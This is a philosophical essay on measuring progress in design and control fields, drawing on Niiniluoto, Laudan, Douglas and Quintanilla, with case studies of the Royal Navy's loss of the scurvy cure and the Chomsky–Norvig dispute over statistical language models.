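# How to judge progress in fields that aim at design or control

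## What does progress mean when the aim is to make something work?

Progress in a research field is improvement relative to a goal. Philosophers have mostly studied it in law-seeking fields such as physics, which mainly aim to find general laws or theories that hold without exception. Practical fields, such as engineering, clinical psychology, computer security and much of AI safety research, mainly aim to build working systems or control risks.

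A subject can advance in understanding without advancing in practice, or the reverse. In 1906 the Russian scientist Nikolai Joukowski published a theorem that gives the lift on a wing from the density and speed of the air and the strength of its circulation around the wing. The theorem was a large advance in the theory of flight, but it did not by itself make any aircraft safer. In 1935 the prototype of Boeing's B-17 bomber crashed just after take-off because the crew had not released a lock on the control surfaces. Pilots responded by writing a checklist, which made the aircraft safer to fly but added nothing to anyone's understanding of lift. How far aeronautics progressed in either year therefore depends on which aim is being judged.

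Calling a change "progress" is a value judgement. *Scientific Progress*, Ilkka Niiniluoto's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2002, revised 2024), defines a step from stage A to stage B as progress if B is better than A by some standard, which depends on the aims of the activity. A history of what a field did therefore cannot by itself settle whether the field progressed, because someone also has to supply a standard and defend it.

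Niiniluoto also distinguishes progress from quality and impact, which people often measure instead. Quality concerns how skilfully researchers work, while progress concerns the results. Skilful work makes progress more likely, but a well-run project can fail to find anything important and a clumsier one can get lucky. Impact is influence on other researchers. Ben Martin and John Irvine proposed in 1983 to tie scientific progress to impact, and the idea has some merit, since nobody advances a science without changing what other scientists think. But a much-cited paper may have misled its readers, and citation counts don't measure what a paper contains. Money and professional standing can also help a field progress, but a field can gain more of both every year without progressing.

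### Real and apparent progress

People in a field can be wrong about whether they have made progress. Real progress means getting closer to the goal, and apparent progress means seeming to get closer on the available evidence. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a small airline halves its risk of a fatal crash. If it had no crashes last year and has none this year, its accident record won't show the improvement. Another airline that had one crash last year and none this year looks safer, but it may have changed nothing.

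Niiniluoto, in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, states the distinction in symbols for the case of theories. Let C* be the complete truth about some question, and let Tr(H, C*) be the closeness of theory H to it, on a scale whose top value is 1. A step from H to a new theory H′ is real progress if

Tr(H, C*) < Tr(H′, C*).

Nobody knows C*, so nobody can check this directly. What researchers can do is list the possible answers C₁, C₂ and so on, give each a probability on the evidence E, and work out how close H is to them on average, with the probabilities as weights:

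ver(H | E) = Σ P(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(H, Cᵢ).

The step from H to H′ seems progressive if ver(H | E) < ver(H′ | E). In the simplest case, two rival answers each score 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the first is 70% likely on the evidence, the expected scores are 0.7 and 0.3, so switching from the second to the first seems progressive. If the second answer happens to be true, the switch is a step backwards, even though the researchers reasoned well.

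Progress also depends on whether it is measured from a starting point or towards a destination. In Niiniluoto's example, a traveller who wants to get as far from Helsinki as possible measures the distance covered, while one who wants to reach San Francisco measures the distance left. The two measures are certain to agree only if there is a single road. An aviation authority that wants fewer deaths each year measures from a starting point, whereas a team building an aircraft measures how close it is to meeting a specification, which is a statement of what a system must do that is precise enough to test.

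Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought we should measure science only from its starting point and give up the idea that it is nearing a final true account. Niiniluoto disagrees. He thinks real progress depends on how far science still is from the truth, and only our estimates of progress have to rest on evidence about how far it has come. He answers the worry that the truth may be infinitely far off with an analogy from arithmetic. Both 5 and 8 are infinitely far from infinity, yet 8 is nearer than 5 to 10 and to any larger number. Similarly, we can compare two theories with the complete truth expressible in a vocabulary that covers both, without bringing in the ultimate truth.

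Progress is often easier to judge in practical fields than in physics, because engineers can specify their goal before they start. However, what they build may meet the specification and still not do what its users needed.

### Which goals is it rational to have?

Niiniluoto calls a goal reachable if one can attain it in a finite number of steps and a finite time. A goal is utopian, and allows no progress, if one can neither attain it nor get nearer to it, as with walking to the moon. Moral perfection is neither reachable nor utopian, because people can approach it but nobody attains it. The same is probably true of an air transport system that never has an accident. Niiniluoto also calls a goal recognisable if there is a routine test for whether someone has reached it or come nearer.

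In *The Philosophy of Progress*, the American philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) argued that it is irrational to adopt a goal if we do not know how to achieve it, could not recognise it if we had achieved it and could not tell whether we were getting closer. He thought this was true of the goal most philosophers assign to science, which is to find true theories. Aiming for theories that are merely closer to the truth did not help, in his view, because nobody had a plausible criterion for telling which of two theories is closer. On Niiniluoto's reading, Laudan went further in his books and required a rational goal to be both reachable and recognisable.

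Niiniluoto replies that this asks too much, and that it can be rational to keep a goal as long as there are reasonable indicators of progress towards it. That seems right as an answer to the stronger demand, but it doesn't answer Laudan's complaint that we cannot even tell whether we are getting closer, because Laudan denied that truth has usable indicators. The dispute is then about how good the indicators are. Niiniluoto proposes expected closeness to the truth, ver(H | E), which is only as trustworthy as the probabilities used to calculate it. He concedes that estimating it is as hard as the problem of induction, which is how past observations can justify beliefs about what nobody has observed.

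Laudan also objected to goals that their advocates cannot define clearly. *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* gives a useful answer, which is that people often pursue an obscure goal by eliminating what it is not. Safety engineers, for example, may have no complete definition of a safe aircraft but still agree that one whose doors open in flight is unsafe, and fix the doors. Such fixes show progress but not how much work remains, since the engineers do not know how many faults are left.

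### Four accounts of scientific progress

Closeness to the truth is one of four standards of scientific progress that philosophers commonly defend. Dellsén compares the four in *Scientific Progress*. They all apply to improvements in theories and other representations of the world, not to things like better funding or training for scientists.

The case for closeness to the truth, or truthlikeness, starts from examples like the history of the atom. John Dalton took atoms to be indivisible. J. J. Thomson concluded that they contain electrons, Ernest Rutherford that most of their mass sits in a nucleus, and Niels Bohr that their electrons gain and lose energy only in fixed amounts. All these theories are false, yet each looks like an improvement on the one before. Karl Popper defined a theory as closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and fewer false ones. In 1974 Pavel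 Tichý and David Miller showed that this definition could not rank two false theories, which is the case that matters most. Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie replaced it with measures of how similar the world would be, if the theory were true, to the world as it is. On such measures, adding a true statement to a false theory can move it further from the truth. There are 8 planets, so the theory that there are 9 or 20 is false but may not be far off. Add the true statement that there are 8 or 20, and it follows that there are 20, which is worse. Miller's lasting objection is that the ranking may depend on language. The same step can count as progress or regress depending on the vocabulary in which the theories are stated, and it is doubtful that science has a privileged vocabulary.

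Laudan, having given up on truth, proposed to count solved problems. On his definition a theory solves an empirical problem if a description of the puzzling state of affairs follows from the theory together with the initial conditions. The theory does not have to be true. Bohr's theory solved the problem of why hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths, and Rutherford's did not. On the other side of the ledger Laudan put anomalies, which are problems that a theory fails to solve and some rival solves, and conceptual problems, such as an inconsistency within the theory or a clash with another accepted one. The formula is

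problem-solving effectiveness = empirical problems solved − (anomalies + conceptual problems),

with each problem weighted by its importance. The philosopher Alexander Bird objects that this lets in too much. In the fourteenth century Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A false theory that "explained" this non-existent effect would have solved a problem by Oresme's lights, and on Laudan's formula it would count as progress.

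The formula also needs a way to count solved problems. Newton's mechanics gives the position of Mars at every moment, so working out the planet's orbit could count as solving one problem or infinitely many. In her critique of Laudan's theory, *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, Noretta Koertge took it to imply that each theory solves infinitely many problems. Laudan answered that the sum includes only problems a theory has actually solved, that these concern states of affairs somebody has already observed, and that observations are finite in number. This makes the total finite, but it still depends on how observations are recorded. Newton's theory would be credited with twenty-four times as many solved problems if an observatory logged Mars every hour instead of once a day.

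Laudan admitted that his theory still lacked clear criteria for telling problems apart and for weighting them. *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* gives a case where the weights matter. Between 1840 and 1885 chemists preferred Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Lavoisier's, which had only one. A defender of Laudan could say that Lavoisier's one problem outweighed Liebig's three, but without an independent way to set the weights, the same defence would save Laudan's formula from any counterexample. Anyone who scores a practical field by the number of faults it has fixed will also have difficulty telling faults apart and weighting them.

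Bird proposed in 2007 that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge. For a claim to be knowledge, it must be true, and scientists must believe it with adequate justification. Bird's main example is René Blondlot, a French physicist who believed in "N-rays" because of highly unreliable observations. Bird's intuition is that Blondlot would have made no progress even if N-rays had, by luck, turned out to exist. Defenders of truthlikeness reply that justification is a means to progress, or a reason for claiming it, but not part of progress itself. The atom is a harder case for Bird, because a false theory can't be knowledge and so it is unclear how replacing one false theory with another could add any. He answers that scientists can know something weaker, such as that the theory is approximately right. But they seldom know at the time how large a margin of error to allow. Juha Saatsi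 has pointed out that assessing how nearly right Newton's mechanics was requires general relativity, which Newton did not have.

Dellsén's 2016 account defines scientific progress as increased understanding, which scientists gain when they grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than before, whether or not they are justified in believing the explanation. Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles in a fluid, relied on a theory of heat that was still highly speculative, but Dellsén counts it as progress. By contrast, someone who learns that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks around the city gains knowledge without understanding anything better. Dellsén later tied understanding to a grasp of what depends on what, such as how effects depend on causes. Bird objected that the discovery of X-rays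 in 1895 involved no such grasp and was surely progress. Dellsén's *The Noetic Approach* also extends the account beyond scientists, defining progress as making information public so that relevant members of society can understand more. Niiniluoto considers what engineers or doctors learn from science an important consequence of scientific progress, but not progress itself.

The choice among these standards can change how much progress a whole field appears to have made. *Thinking about Progress* (Dellsén, Lawler and Norton) examines the case of philosophy, where estimates range from no progress to answers to all the big questions. Pessimists point to disagreement among philosophers. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers, the most popular view had less than 60% support on 23 of the 30 questions. If progress means growth in knowledge, this disagreement is damaging, because it is hard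 to be justified in a belief that equally able and well-informed colleagues reject. If progress means getting closer to the truth, disagreement matters much less, since some philosophers may have done so even if others disagree with them. Optimists and pessimists often haven't stated their standards, so it is unclear how much they disagree about philosophy's record, if at all.

### What is and what is to be

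All four accounts are about how well people represent the world, but a practical field has to change it. Franssen, van de Poel and colleagues find this contrast in two writers of the 1960s in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Philosophy of Technology* (revised July 2026). Henryk Skolimowski wrote in 1966 that science is concerned with what is and technology with what is to be. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon wrote that scientists ask how things are and engineers ask how they ought to be. According to Jarvie's *The Social Character of Technological Problems* (1966), Skolimowski concluded that science progresses towards truth, while technology progresses by finding ever more efficient solutions. This raises the question of how to measure efficiency.

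Mario Bunge, an Argentine philosopher trained in physics, took a more moderate view. He held that technology is applied science but also has theories of its own. Technologists use some substantive theories, which describe the things they act on, such as the airflow over a wing, and come largely from science. They also use operative theories, which are about the action itself, such as how far apart to space aircraft approaching an airport. Operative theories grow out of applied research, though the people who develop them work much as scientists do, by building idealised models and correcting them against data.

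Franssen and colleagues see no necessary conflict between the two positions, since Skolimowski and Simon describe what technologists aim for and Bunge describes how they pursue it. The difference matters for judging progress because a field can have theories and methods that would satisfy Bunge and still have produced nothing that works.

Few fields aim only at understanding or only at making things work. Heather Douglas would drop the distinction and judge all of science by its growing power to predict and intervene. Engineers do much research on how materials and components behave, because the sciences often do not supply the detail they need, and experimental physicists depend on machines that someone must design and get working. It is therefore more useful to choose a standard for each claim than for each field. A clinical psychologist may claim that a therapy relieves panic attacks,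 and also that it does so by changing how patients interpret a racing heart. Testing the first claim means comparing how patients fare with how they would have fared without the therapy. The second claim is about how the mind works, and it can be false even if every patient gets better.

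## Is a growing power to predict and intervene enough?

Suppose a therapy relieves panic attacks, but its inventors misunderstand why it works. By the definition Heather Douglas proposes in *Pure Science and the Problem of Progress* (2014), the therapy would still be scientific progress, because it gives people a new power. Douglas would judge all of science this way, including physics. If she is right, practical fields such as engineering do not need a separate standard.

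### What survives a scientific revolution

Her argument starts from a difficulty in Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn held that scientists in a mature field normally work within a paradigm, a set of shared assumptions about what the world contains, which methods to trust and which problems are worth solving. Progress within a paradigm is easy to describe, since scientists solve more and more of its problems. In a revolution they replace the paradigm and its list of problems, and they drop some questions that the old theory answered. Before Lavoisier, chemists explained why metals are shiny and malleable by supposing that all metals contain phlogiston, a substance that escapes in burning. Lavoisier's chemistry had no phlogiston, and his successors set the question aside. Philosophers call such cases Kuhn losses.

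Kuhn believed that science progresses through revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a new paradigm keeps a relatively large part of the old one's ability to solve problems. But if scientists drop some solved problems and add others, they need a reason to call the new set better, and Kuhn had no measure that applied both before and after a revolution. Douglas doubts that closeness to the truth can be that measure, because measuring it requires a fixed language and a revolution changes the language.

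### Pure and applied science

Douglas thinks Kuhn got into this difficulty by looking only at theory. He assumed that real science is pure science, done to understand nature, and that applied science merely uses its results.

She traces this picture to the nineteenth century. William Whewell, who coined the word "scientist" in 1833, studied the tides partly to prevent deaths from badly timed boat landings, and he saw no division between that work and theory. The division hardened in the 1870s and 1880s, when professors wanted public money for research with no immediate use. T. H. Huxley argued in 1880 that applied science is nothing but pure science applied to particular problems. Three years later the American physicist Henry Rowland complained that newspapers praised inventors who had grown rich on the ideas of greater minds. One of his critics pointed out that Rowland himself took out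 patents and worked as an industrial consultant. In 1945 Vannevar Bush used the same picture to argue for public funding of basic research in the United States.

By then pure science had also taken on a political meaning. Scientists in Britain founded the Society for Freedom in Science in 1940 to defend it against Soviet-style planning. Kuhn trained at Harvard in this climate, and in his book he praises mature scientific communities for their "unparalleled insulation" from the demands of everyday life.

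Douglas then argues that there is no sound way to separate pure from applied research. The distinction can't depend on where people work, because universities do applied research and companies do pure research. It can't depend on content either, because attempts at application have produced theoretical breakthroughs and theoretical work has led to new applications. The remaining option is the scientist's intention, as in Donald Stokes's 1997 definition of basic research as research that seeks to widen the understanding of a field's phenomena. Douglas answers that applied research does this too, because a theory seldom fits a particular case without further discovery. She adds that good intentions don't set the limits of anyone's responsibility, so scientists who wanted only to understand nature may still have to answer for how others use their work.

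The argument about intention is the weakest part of Douglas's case. It shows that scientists can't use pure motives as an excuse, and that one project can serve both pure and applied aims, but not that the aims are the same. One team may want to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and another how arteries respond to it. They could run the same experiment and still need to learn different things from it. But Douglas doesn't need this argument. To measure progress by practical power, she only has to show that practical power is an achievement of science in its own right, which could be true even if some science is pure.

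Kuhn's difficulty looks easier to solve if the power to predict and intervene counts as progress. Douglas defines scientific progress as increased capacity "to predict, control, manipulate, and intervene in various contexts". A revolution may destroy an explanation, such as an intuitive grasp of what light is, but astronomers who give up a theory of gravity can still predict eclipses. Douglas holds that people rarely lose these capacities when theories change. The only loss she could think of was astrological prediction, and she doubts that it was ever successful.

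She admits that progress in this sense is hard to quantify, because it is unclear how to count capacities or how much weight to give each. She thinks this does not matter, since Kuhn's problem was to say whether later science is better at all, which requires knowing only the direction of change. But if a field gains one capacity and loses another, even the direction depends on how much weight each gets. Her answer to Kuhn therefore relies heavily on the claim that losses are rare.

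### Success and reliability

Nicholas Rescher defended a similar view in 1977, defining scientific progress as "the increasing success of applications in problem-solving and control" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He accepted, with some qualifications, that theories describe reality, but he did not measure progress by how accurately they describe it. A more radical view, which the statistician L. J. Savage called behavioralism, is that science produces no knowledge, only recommendations for action. Accepting a hypothesis then means deciding to act as if it were true, and science progresses when people who follow its recommendations get more of what they want.

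Nancy Cartwright and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the ultimate goal of science should be reliability rather than truth. One reason Cartwright gives in *Why Trust Science?* is that many things scientists produce, such as thermometers and disease classifications, can be reliable but are neither true nor false. Scientists rely on these things to test general laws, so the laws are no more trustworthy than the instruments and classifications behind them. Cartwright and her colleagues attribute the reliability of science to a "tangle" of theories, instruments, experiments and data-collection habits working together, not to any single rigorous method. A review of *The Tangle of Science* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that philosophers who aim at truth look for deeper foundations for a claim, which does not in the first instance establish what the claim means in practice.

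Cartwright also thinks that calling something reliable raises the question of what it is reliable for. A kitchen thermometer may be good enough for roasting meat but useless for detecting a fever. Reliability is therefore a more demanding standard than increased capacity alone, because anyone who claims it has to say for which purpose and in what conditions. Douglas agrees that success in one setting does not ensure success in another, as the Royal Navy found to its detriment in the nineteenth century.

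### How the Royal Navy lost the cure for scurvy

Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C. The gums swell, the teeth loosen, old wounds hurt again, and untreated patients die. People found the cure several times. Harriette Chick's *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (1953) describes four ships that left England in 1600 to establish the East India Company. The crew of one had lemon juice every day and stayed healthy, while 105 men died of scurvy on the other three. John Woodall recommended lemons, limes and oranges in a manual for ships' surgeons in 1612, as Hughes notes in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*.

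In 1747 James Lind, the physician on HMS Salisbury, ran a controlled trial on twelve sailors with scurvy. He gave them all the same basic diet and tried each of six treatments on two men. The treatments were cider, vinegar, elixir of vitriol (a preparation of sulphuric acid), sea water, a medicinal paste containing garlic and mustard seed, and two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the men eating it was fit for duty and the other was well enough to nurse the rest.

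The Navy did not issue lemon juice regularly until 1795. The James Lind Library defends the officials responsible for at least the first thirty years of the delay, because they were receiving many suggestions about scurvy and lemon juice was an old remedy. Lind had also recommended boiling the juice down to preserve it, which destroys much of the vitamin, and he never tested the result. Lemon juice greatly reduced scurvy once the Navy adopted it. The Navy's hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810.

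By Douglas's standard this was clearly progress, although nobody knew why lemons worked. Many people credited their acidity. About 1860 the Admiralty switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. According to Maciej Cegłowski's essay on the blog Idle Words (2010), the main reason was colonial, since the limes came from British plantations. Limes are also more acidic, so on the popular theory they should have worked even better, and people called the juice of either fruit "lime juice". Lind's trial had already given some reason to doubt the theory, since vinegar and sulphuric acid did not have the same effect as the fruit.

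In *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918), Chick and colleagues found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless.

Few people noticed at the time, because steamships had made most voyages much shorter than the four to eight months scurvy can take to appear on a poor diet. Sailors stayed well whether or not their juice worked. The failure came to light in 1875, when an Arctic expedition under George Nares suffered badly from scurvy within months despite a good supply of lime juice. An Admiralty commission could not explain it. An 1850 expedition that carried lemon juice had stayed largely free of the disease through two hard years in the Arctic. According to Chick, nobody noticed the difference in juice for forty years, until a researcher named Smith searched the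 Admiralty's records.

Meanwhile, doctors had begun to doubt that citrus juice had ever worked against scurvy. Bacteriologists had recently explained cholera and tuberculosis, and some physicians proposed that scurvy was a slow poisoning by ptomaines, substances that bacteria were thought to produce in badly preserved meat. Some evidence came from an Arctic expedition of 1894–97, on which men who ate fresh bear meat without lime juice stayed healthy, while men who took lime juice with canned and salted meat fell ill.

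Frederick Jackson, the expedition's leader, then tested the theory on monkeys with Vaughan Harley. A medical editorial, *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), describes the results. Monkeys that ate meat from a freshly opened tin did not get scurvy, but those that ate meat from a tin opened days earlier developed what looked like scurvy. A third group ate the older meat with an apple or a banana every day and got a milder form of the disease. The editorial calls the experiments strong support for the ptomaine theory, though not proof. But a missing nutrient would explain the third group's milder illness at least as well as ptomaines would.

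The editorial also suggests that cleaner ships, shorter voyages and better food might explain part of the earlier fall in scurvy. The doubt was sensible, because case counts alone do not show what would have happened without the juice. These changes explain well why sailors on lime juice stayed healthy in the 1860s, but they are a poor explanation of the effect lemon juice had in the 1790s.

Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, in 1901–04, tried to prevent scurvy by avoiding tainted meat. Its doctors inspected the tins as the crew opened them, but scurvy broke out anyway. Fresh seal meat and home-grown watercress cured it. Scott concluded that the inspections had missed small traces of poison, so he replaced the usual preserved meat with seal for the sledge journeys. He had the seal meat boiled repeatedly to make it lighter, and the boiling destroyed its vitamin C. On the main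 journey south, all three men developed symptoms of scurvy.

Other doctors explained and treated scurvy differently. *Scurvy among the Troops* (1900) reports that Almroth Wright blamed excess acid in the blood and recommended salts such as lactate of soda. Scott's last expedition carried a sodium salt to try if needed.

### Does a theory protect a capacity?

The loss was only partial. Doctors could still cure scurvy with fresh food. Those who blamed ptomaines also correctly predicted that fresh meat would prevent it, a fact that doctors who blamed a lack of vegetables had trouble explaining. So doctors in 1900 knew more about meat than doctors in 1800 did, but less about lemon juice. Whether that was progress depends on how much weight each ability should get, the question Douglas set aside. For a navy it was surely a step backwards, because fresh meat, unlike lemon juice, does not keep on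 a long voyage.

Douglas could reply that one case doesn't refute a claim that something is rare. She could also say that the Admiralty lost the cure through a purchasing decision, not a change of theory. That is true of the switch in 1860. But the ptomaine theory then made the cure harder to recover, because it gave doctors a reason to dismiss the old results as superstition.

A crew that followed the instructions of 1795 to the letter did not need a better theory to protect the cure. The trouble began when the Admiralty changed the recipe, because it then had to know which features of lemon juice mattered, and the acid theory was wrong about that. Edward Armston-Sheret notes in *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise* (2024) that there was little understanding of why citrus fruit worked, and that faith in lime juice declined as storage and boiling destroyed much of its vitamin C. Someone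 who knew about the vitamin would have blamed the storage, but without that knowledge it was natural to blame the juice.

A true theory would have helped, but a false theory can be worse than none, and a good test can protect the power to intervene before anyone has the full theory. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich reported that guinea pigs on a diet of cereals develop a disease very like scurvy. They were lucky in their choice of animal, since most mammals make their own vitamin C. From then on, researchers could test a batch of juice without waiting for sailors to fall ill. Chick's team showed in 1918 that the Navy's lime juice was worthless, though Albert Szent-Györgyi did not isolate the vitamin until 1932. The team knew only that some foods contained a substance that prevented scurvy, and roughly how heating or drying affected it. Most doctors had accepted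 by about 1920 that scurvy is a deficiency disease, according to Guly in *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration* (2011).

### Objections to Douglas's standard

Bird's goat's-blood objection to Laudan is awkward for any account of progress that does not mention truth. Kuhn and Laudan cannot easily avoid it because, as Yafeng Shan explains, they let the scientific community judge whether it has made progress.

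Douglas has a good answer to this. Her standard requires that someone can actually split a diamond with goat's blood, and nobody can. It rules out false beliefs about what works, but allows false beliefs about why. The ptomaine theory is a harder case, because it was false but led to a correct prediction about fresh meat. Bird could say that doctors learned that fresh meat prevents scurvy, but that the theory itself was no advance. On this description, his account and Douglas's agree about what the doctors gained. But a community can be wrong about which capacities it has. In 1870 the Navy believed it could prevent scurvy on a long voyage, but it had lost that ability ten years earlier.

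Niiniluoto objects that an account like Rescher's or Douglas's in effect reduces scientific progress to progress in science-based technology. Douglas answers that prediction counts as well as control. Astronomers have become much better at predicting how the planets move, even though they can't change their paths. She also thinks explanations matter, because scientists use them to come up with new predictions.

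Defining progress as a growing power to predict and intervene accounts for astronomy, but it values explanation only for what it helps people do or foresee. Anyone who wants to know why metals shine, whether or not the answer predicts anything new, will still feel that the definition leaves something out. This objection is much weaker in practical fields. A safety engineer who reduces accidents has achieved the field's aim, so calling the achievement "only" technological is no criticism.

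Douglas raises the most serious problem herself. By her definition, scientists who developed a pathogen that killed one part of the human population would have made scientific progress, as would those who learned to control other people's thoughts. She expects most scientists to reject this. If they do, she argues, they need a standard that includes an ethical judgement about which capacities are worth having. She thinks scientific knowledge is good by default, but that its likely uses can outweigh that good. She also distinguishes scientific progress from social progress, since a society may misuse a capacity that everyone agrees is good.

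With this concession, a growing power to predict and intervene is no longer enough for progress on her account. Somebody must also judge whether the power is worth having. The paper does not specify who should make that judgement or how. Still, it is useful to separate the question of whether the power has grown from the question of whether it is worth having. For example, a trial can show whether a new pesticide kills more insects, but not whether killing them is worth the damage to the river.

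### Prediction without explanation

Noam Chomsky attacked a standard much like Douglas's at a 2011 symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Computer scientists had been training statistical models on large collections of text and using them to recognise speech and translate. Chomsky acknowledged some successes, but he objected to a notion of success that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data", which he thought was new in the history of science. He compared mere observation to collecting butterflies, and said research should discover the principles that explain the facts.

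Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agreed that engineering success is not the sole measure of science, but he thought it was evidence that a model was at least partly right. He also denied that valuing accurate description was new. To check, he looked through current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that every paper and award was more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight. This is weak evidence, since Norvig was the only judge and admitted that he might be biased.

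Norvig's argument was stronger on Chomsky's own examples. In 1957 Chomsky contrasted "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. English speakers had met neither sentence before, but they recognised at once that only the first was grammatical. Chomsky used the pair to argue that simple statistical models of word order could not account for grammar. But when Fernando Pereira trained such a model on newspaper text, it made the first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, trained on books published before Chomsky made up the example, and the first sentence was still about 10,000 times as probable.

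Norvig conceded one of Chomsky's points. We say "she never fiddles" but "I never fiddle". If enough copies of the word "ever" come between "she" and the verb, a model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words can't determine which form is right. This counts against that type of model, but Norvig pointed out that there were many others.

Norvig also gives examples in which accurate prediction doesn't bring insight. He checked the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against the frequencies of letters in a trillion words of English. "I before E" alone is right 79.3% of the time, but adding the exception for C lowers that to 75.3%, because words like "science" and "ancient" are so common. A table of every four-letter sequence might be far more accurate, but it would give no concise account of how English spelling works. Norvig says that would require a model that includes the sounds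 of words, their syllables and the languages they came from.

In another example, every justice of the US Supreme Court shakes hands with every other. With *n* justices there are

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

handshakes, which comes to 36 for the full court of nine. A table listing the answers for zero to nine justices makes exactly the same predictions as the formula. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the table would have no entry, while the formula would give 45. People with only the table are in the same position as the Admiralty when it switched to limes. They have something that works until conditions change, and no way to tell what a change will do. A trained model is not a mere table, however, since Pereira's handled a sentence it had never seen. How far such a model can go beyond its data is something that people have to find out by testing it.

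Since 2011, developers have trained much larger models to predict the next word in a text. These models write fluent, grammatical prose in many languages, although nobody programmed the rules of grammar into them. They can also keep track of thousands of words at once, so they can handle a long run of "ever". This settles the engineering dispute in Norvig's favour. It also refutes the claim that statistical learning can't produce a command of grammar, which Norvig took to be one of Chomsky's reasons for thinking much of language must be innate.

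The success of large language models does not settle how people learn to speak. The models train on many thousands of times more words than any child hears, so children may still need some inborn knowledge of grammar. Their success also doesn't explain why human languages share the patterns they do. And people can build a model that works without understanding its grammar. Norvig thought researchers could gain insight by studying where a model succeeds and fails and how it improves with more data, but that takes further research, which could fail even if the model writes perfect English. The case for an inborn grammar will weaken as models get better at learning from only as much language as a child hears, but researchers would still need evidence about children to show that children learn in the same way.

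## How can one design be scored against another?

Heather Douglas left open how to count capacities and how to weigh a gain in one against a loss in another. Engineers face the same problem when they compare two designs. A new engine may be more powerful but louder than the old one, and whether it is an improvement depends on how they score power against noise.

Henryk Skolimowski held that technology progresses by finding ever more efficient solutions. He thought each branch of technology has its own functions and its own measure of how well a product performs them. Niiniluoto (2024), in *Assessing Value-Laden Technology*, illustrates the idea with knives that cut, lamps that spread light and planes that fly. On this view, we need to compare lamps only with other lamps.

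Jarvie agreed with Skolimowski that technology has a different philosophy and methodology from science, but he questioned whether it has a single, simple aim. He described technological problems as social in the title of his reply, and lamps show why that matters. A surgeon needs a lamp that shows colours accurately, while a town needs street lamps that last for years and use little power. We can't tell which of these lamps is better just from knowing that lamps are for spreading light. The function of a branch of technology narrows the choice of measure, but the people who use its products have to decide which measure to use.

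### Effectiveness and technical efficiency

The Spanish philosopher Miguel Quintanilla looked for a measure that would apply to every branch and would not depend on anyone's interests. Quintanilla (1998), in *Technical Systems and Technical Progress*, assesses an artefact together with its user and the materials it works on. A washing machine, the person who loads it, the dirty clothes, the water, the soap and the electricity make up one technical system. Let O be the set of results that people intend the system to produce, and R the set of results it actually produces. Its effectiveness is the share of the intended results that it achieves:

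F = |O ∩ R| / |O|.

The vertical bars give the size of a set, and O ∩ R contains the results that are both intended and achieved. Technical efficiency has the same top line, but a different bottom line:

E = |O ∩ R| / |O ∪ R|.

Here O ∪ R contains everything intended, achieved or both. Unwanted results make this set larger, so they lower E but leave F unchanged. Someone who kills a fly with a sledgehammer is fully effective, but the damage to the table makes the method inefficient. Quintanilla suggests using DDT against plagues as a more serious example.

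Quintanilla chose not to use the measures of efficiency that engineers and economists already had. Engineers divide an engine's useful work by the energy it consumes, but many technical systems are not meant to convert energy. Economists divide the value of the results by their cost, but then a machine that uses soap can become more efficient because the price of soap has fallen. Quintanilla's E agrees with the engineers' measure where that measure applies. If an engine consumes 100 joules and does 30 joules of the intended work, the other 70 are waste heat, and E is 30/100, or 0.3.

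Most systems have no natural unit like the joule, so someone has to count results. Suppose a washing machine must remove stains, hold five kilos of clothes, save water, save electricity and finish within an hour. Machines A and B meet every goal except the one-hour limit, and machine C meets all five.

| Machine | Goals met | Side effects | F | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
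| B | 4 of 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| C | 5 of 5 | 5 | 5/5 = 1.0 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

C is the best machine by effectiveness and B is the best by technical efficiency. Neither formula can show which measure to use.

E also depends on how finely someone describes the side effects. Suppose that B's only side effect is shaking the floor, which C does not do. A critic could list the shaking as four effects, because it rattles the crockery, loosens the tiles, wakes the baby and annoys the neighbours. E for B then falls from 4/6 to 4/9, which is below C's 0.5, although B shakes the floor as much as before. Laudan's count of solved problems had the same weakness. The engine's efficiency does not have it, because dividing the waste heat into two streams does not change the total of 70 joules.

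Changing the list of goals has stranger effects. If the makers drop the one-hour goal after the test, all three machines become fully effective. A's technical efficiency rises to 4/8, or 0.5. C's falls to 4/10, or 0.4, because finishing within an hour is now an unintended result. C therefore ranks below A, and it would score slightly higher, 4/9 or 0.44, if it took more than an hour. The formula counts any unintended result against a design, even a welcome one, so a drug that unexpectedly prevented a second disease would also score lower.

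Quintanilla claims that E does not depend on the economic, social or moral value of the goals and results. He rightly points out that two users can agree on what a washing machine does even if one cares most about saving water and the other about getting clothes white. The point is useful, but counting results gives every result the same weight, so a ruined shirt counts as much as a house fire. To correct this, someone would have to judge how much worse the fire is, and Quintanilla wanted to keep out that kind of judgement.

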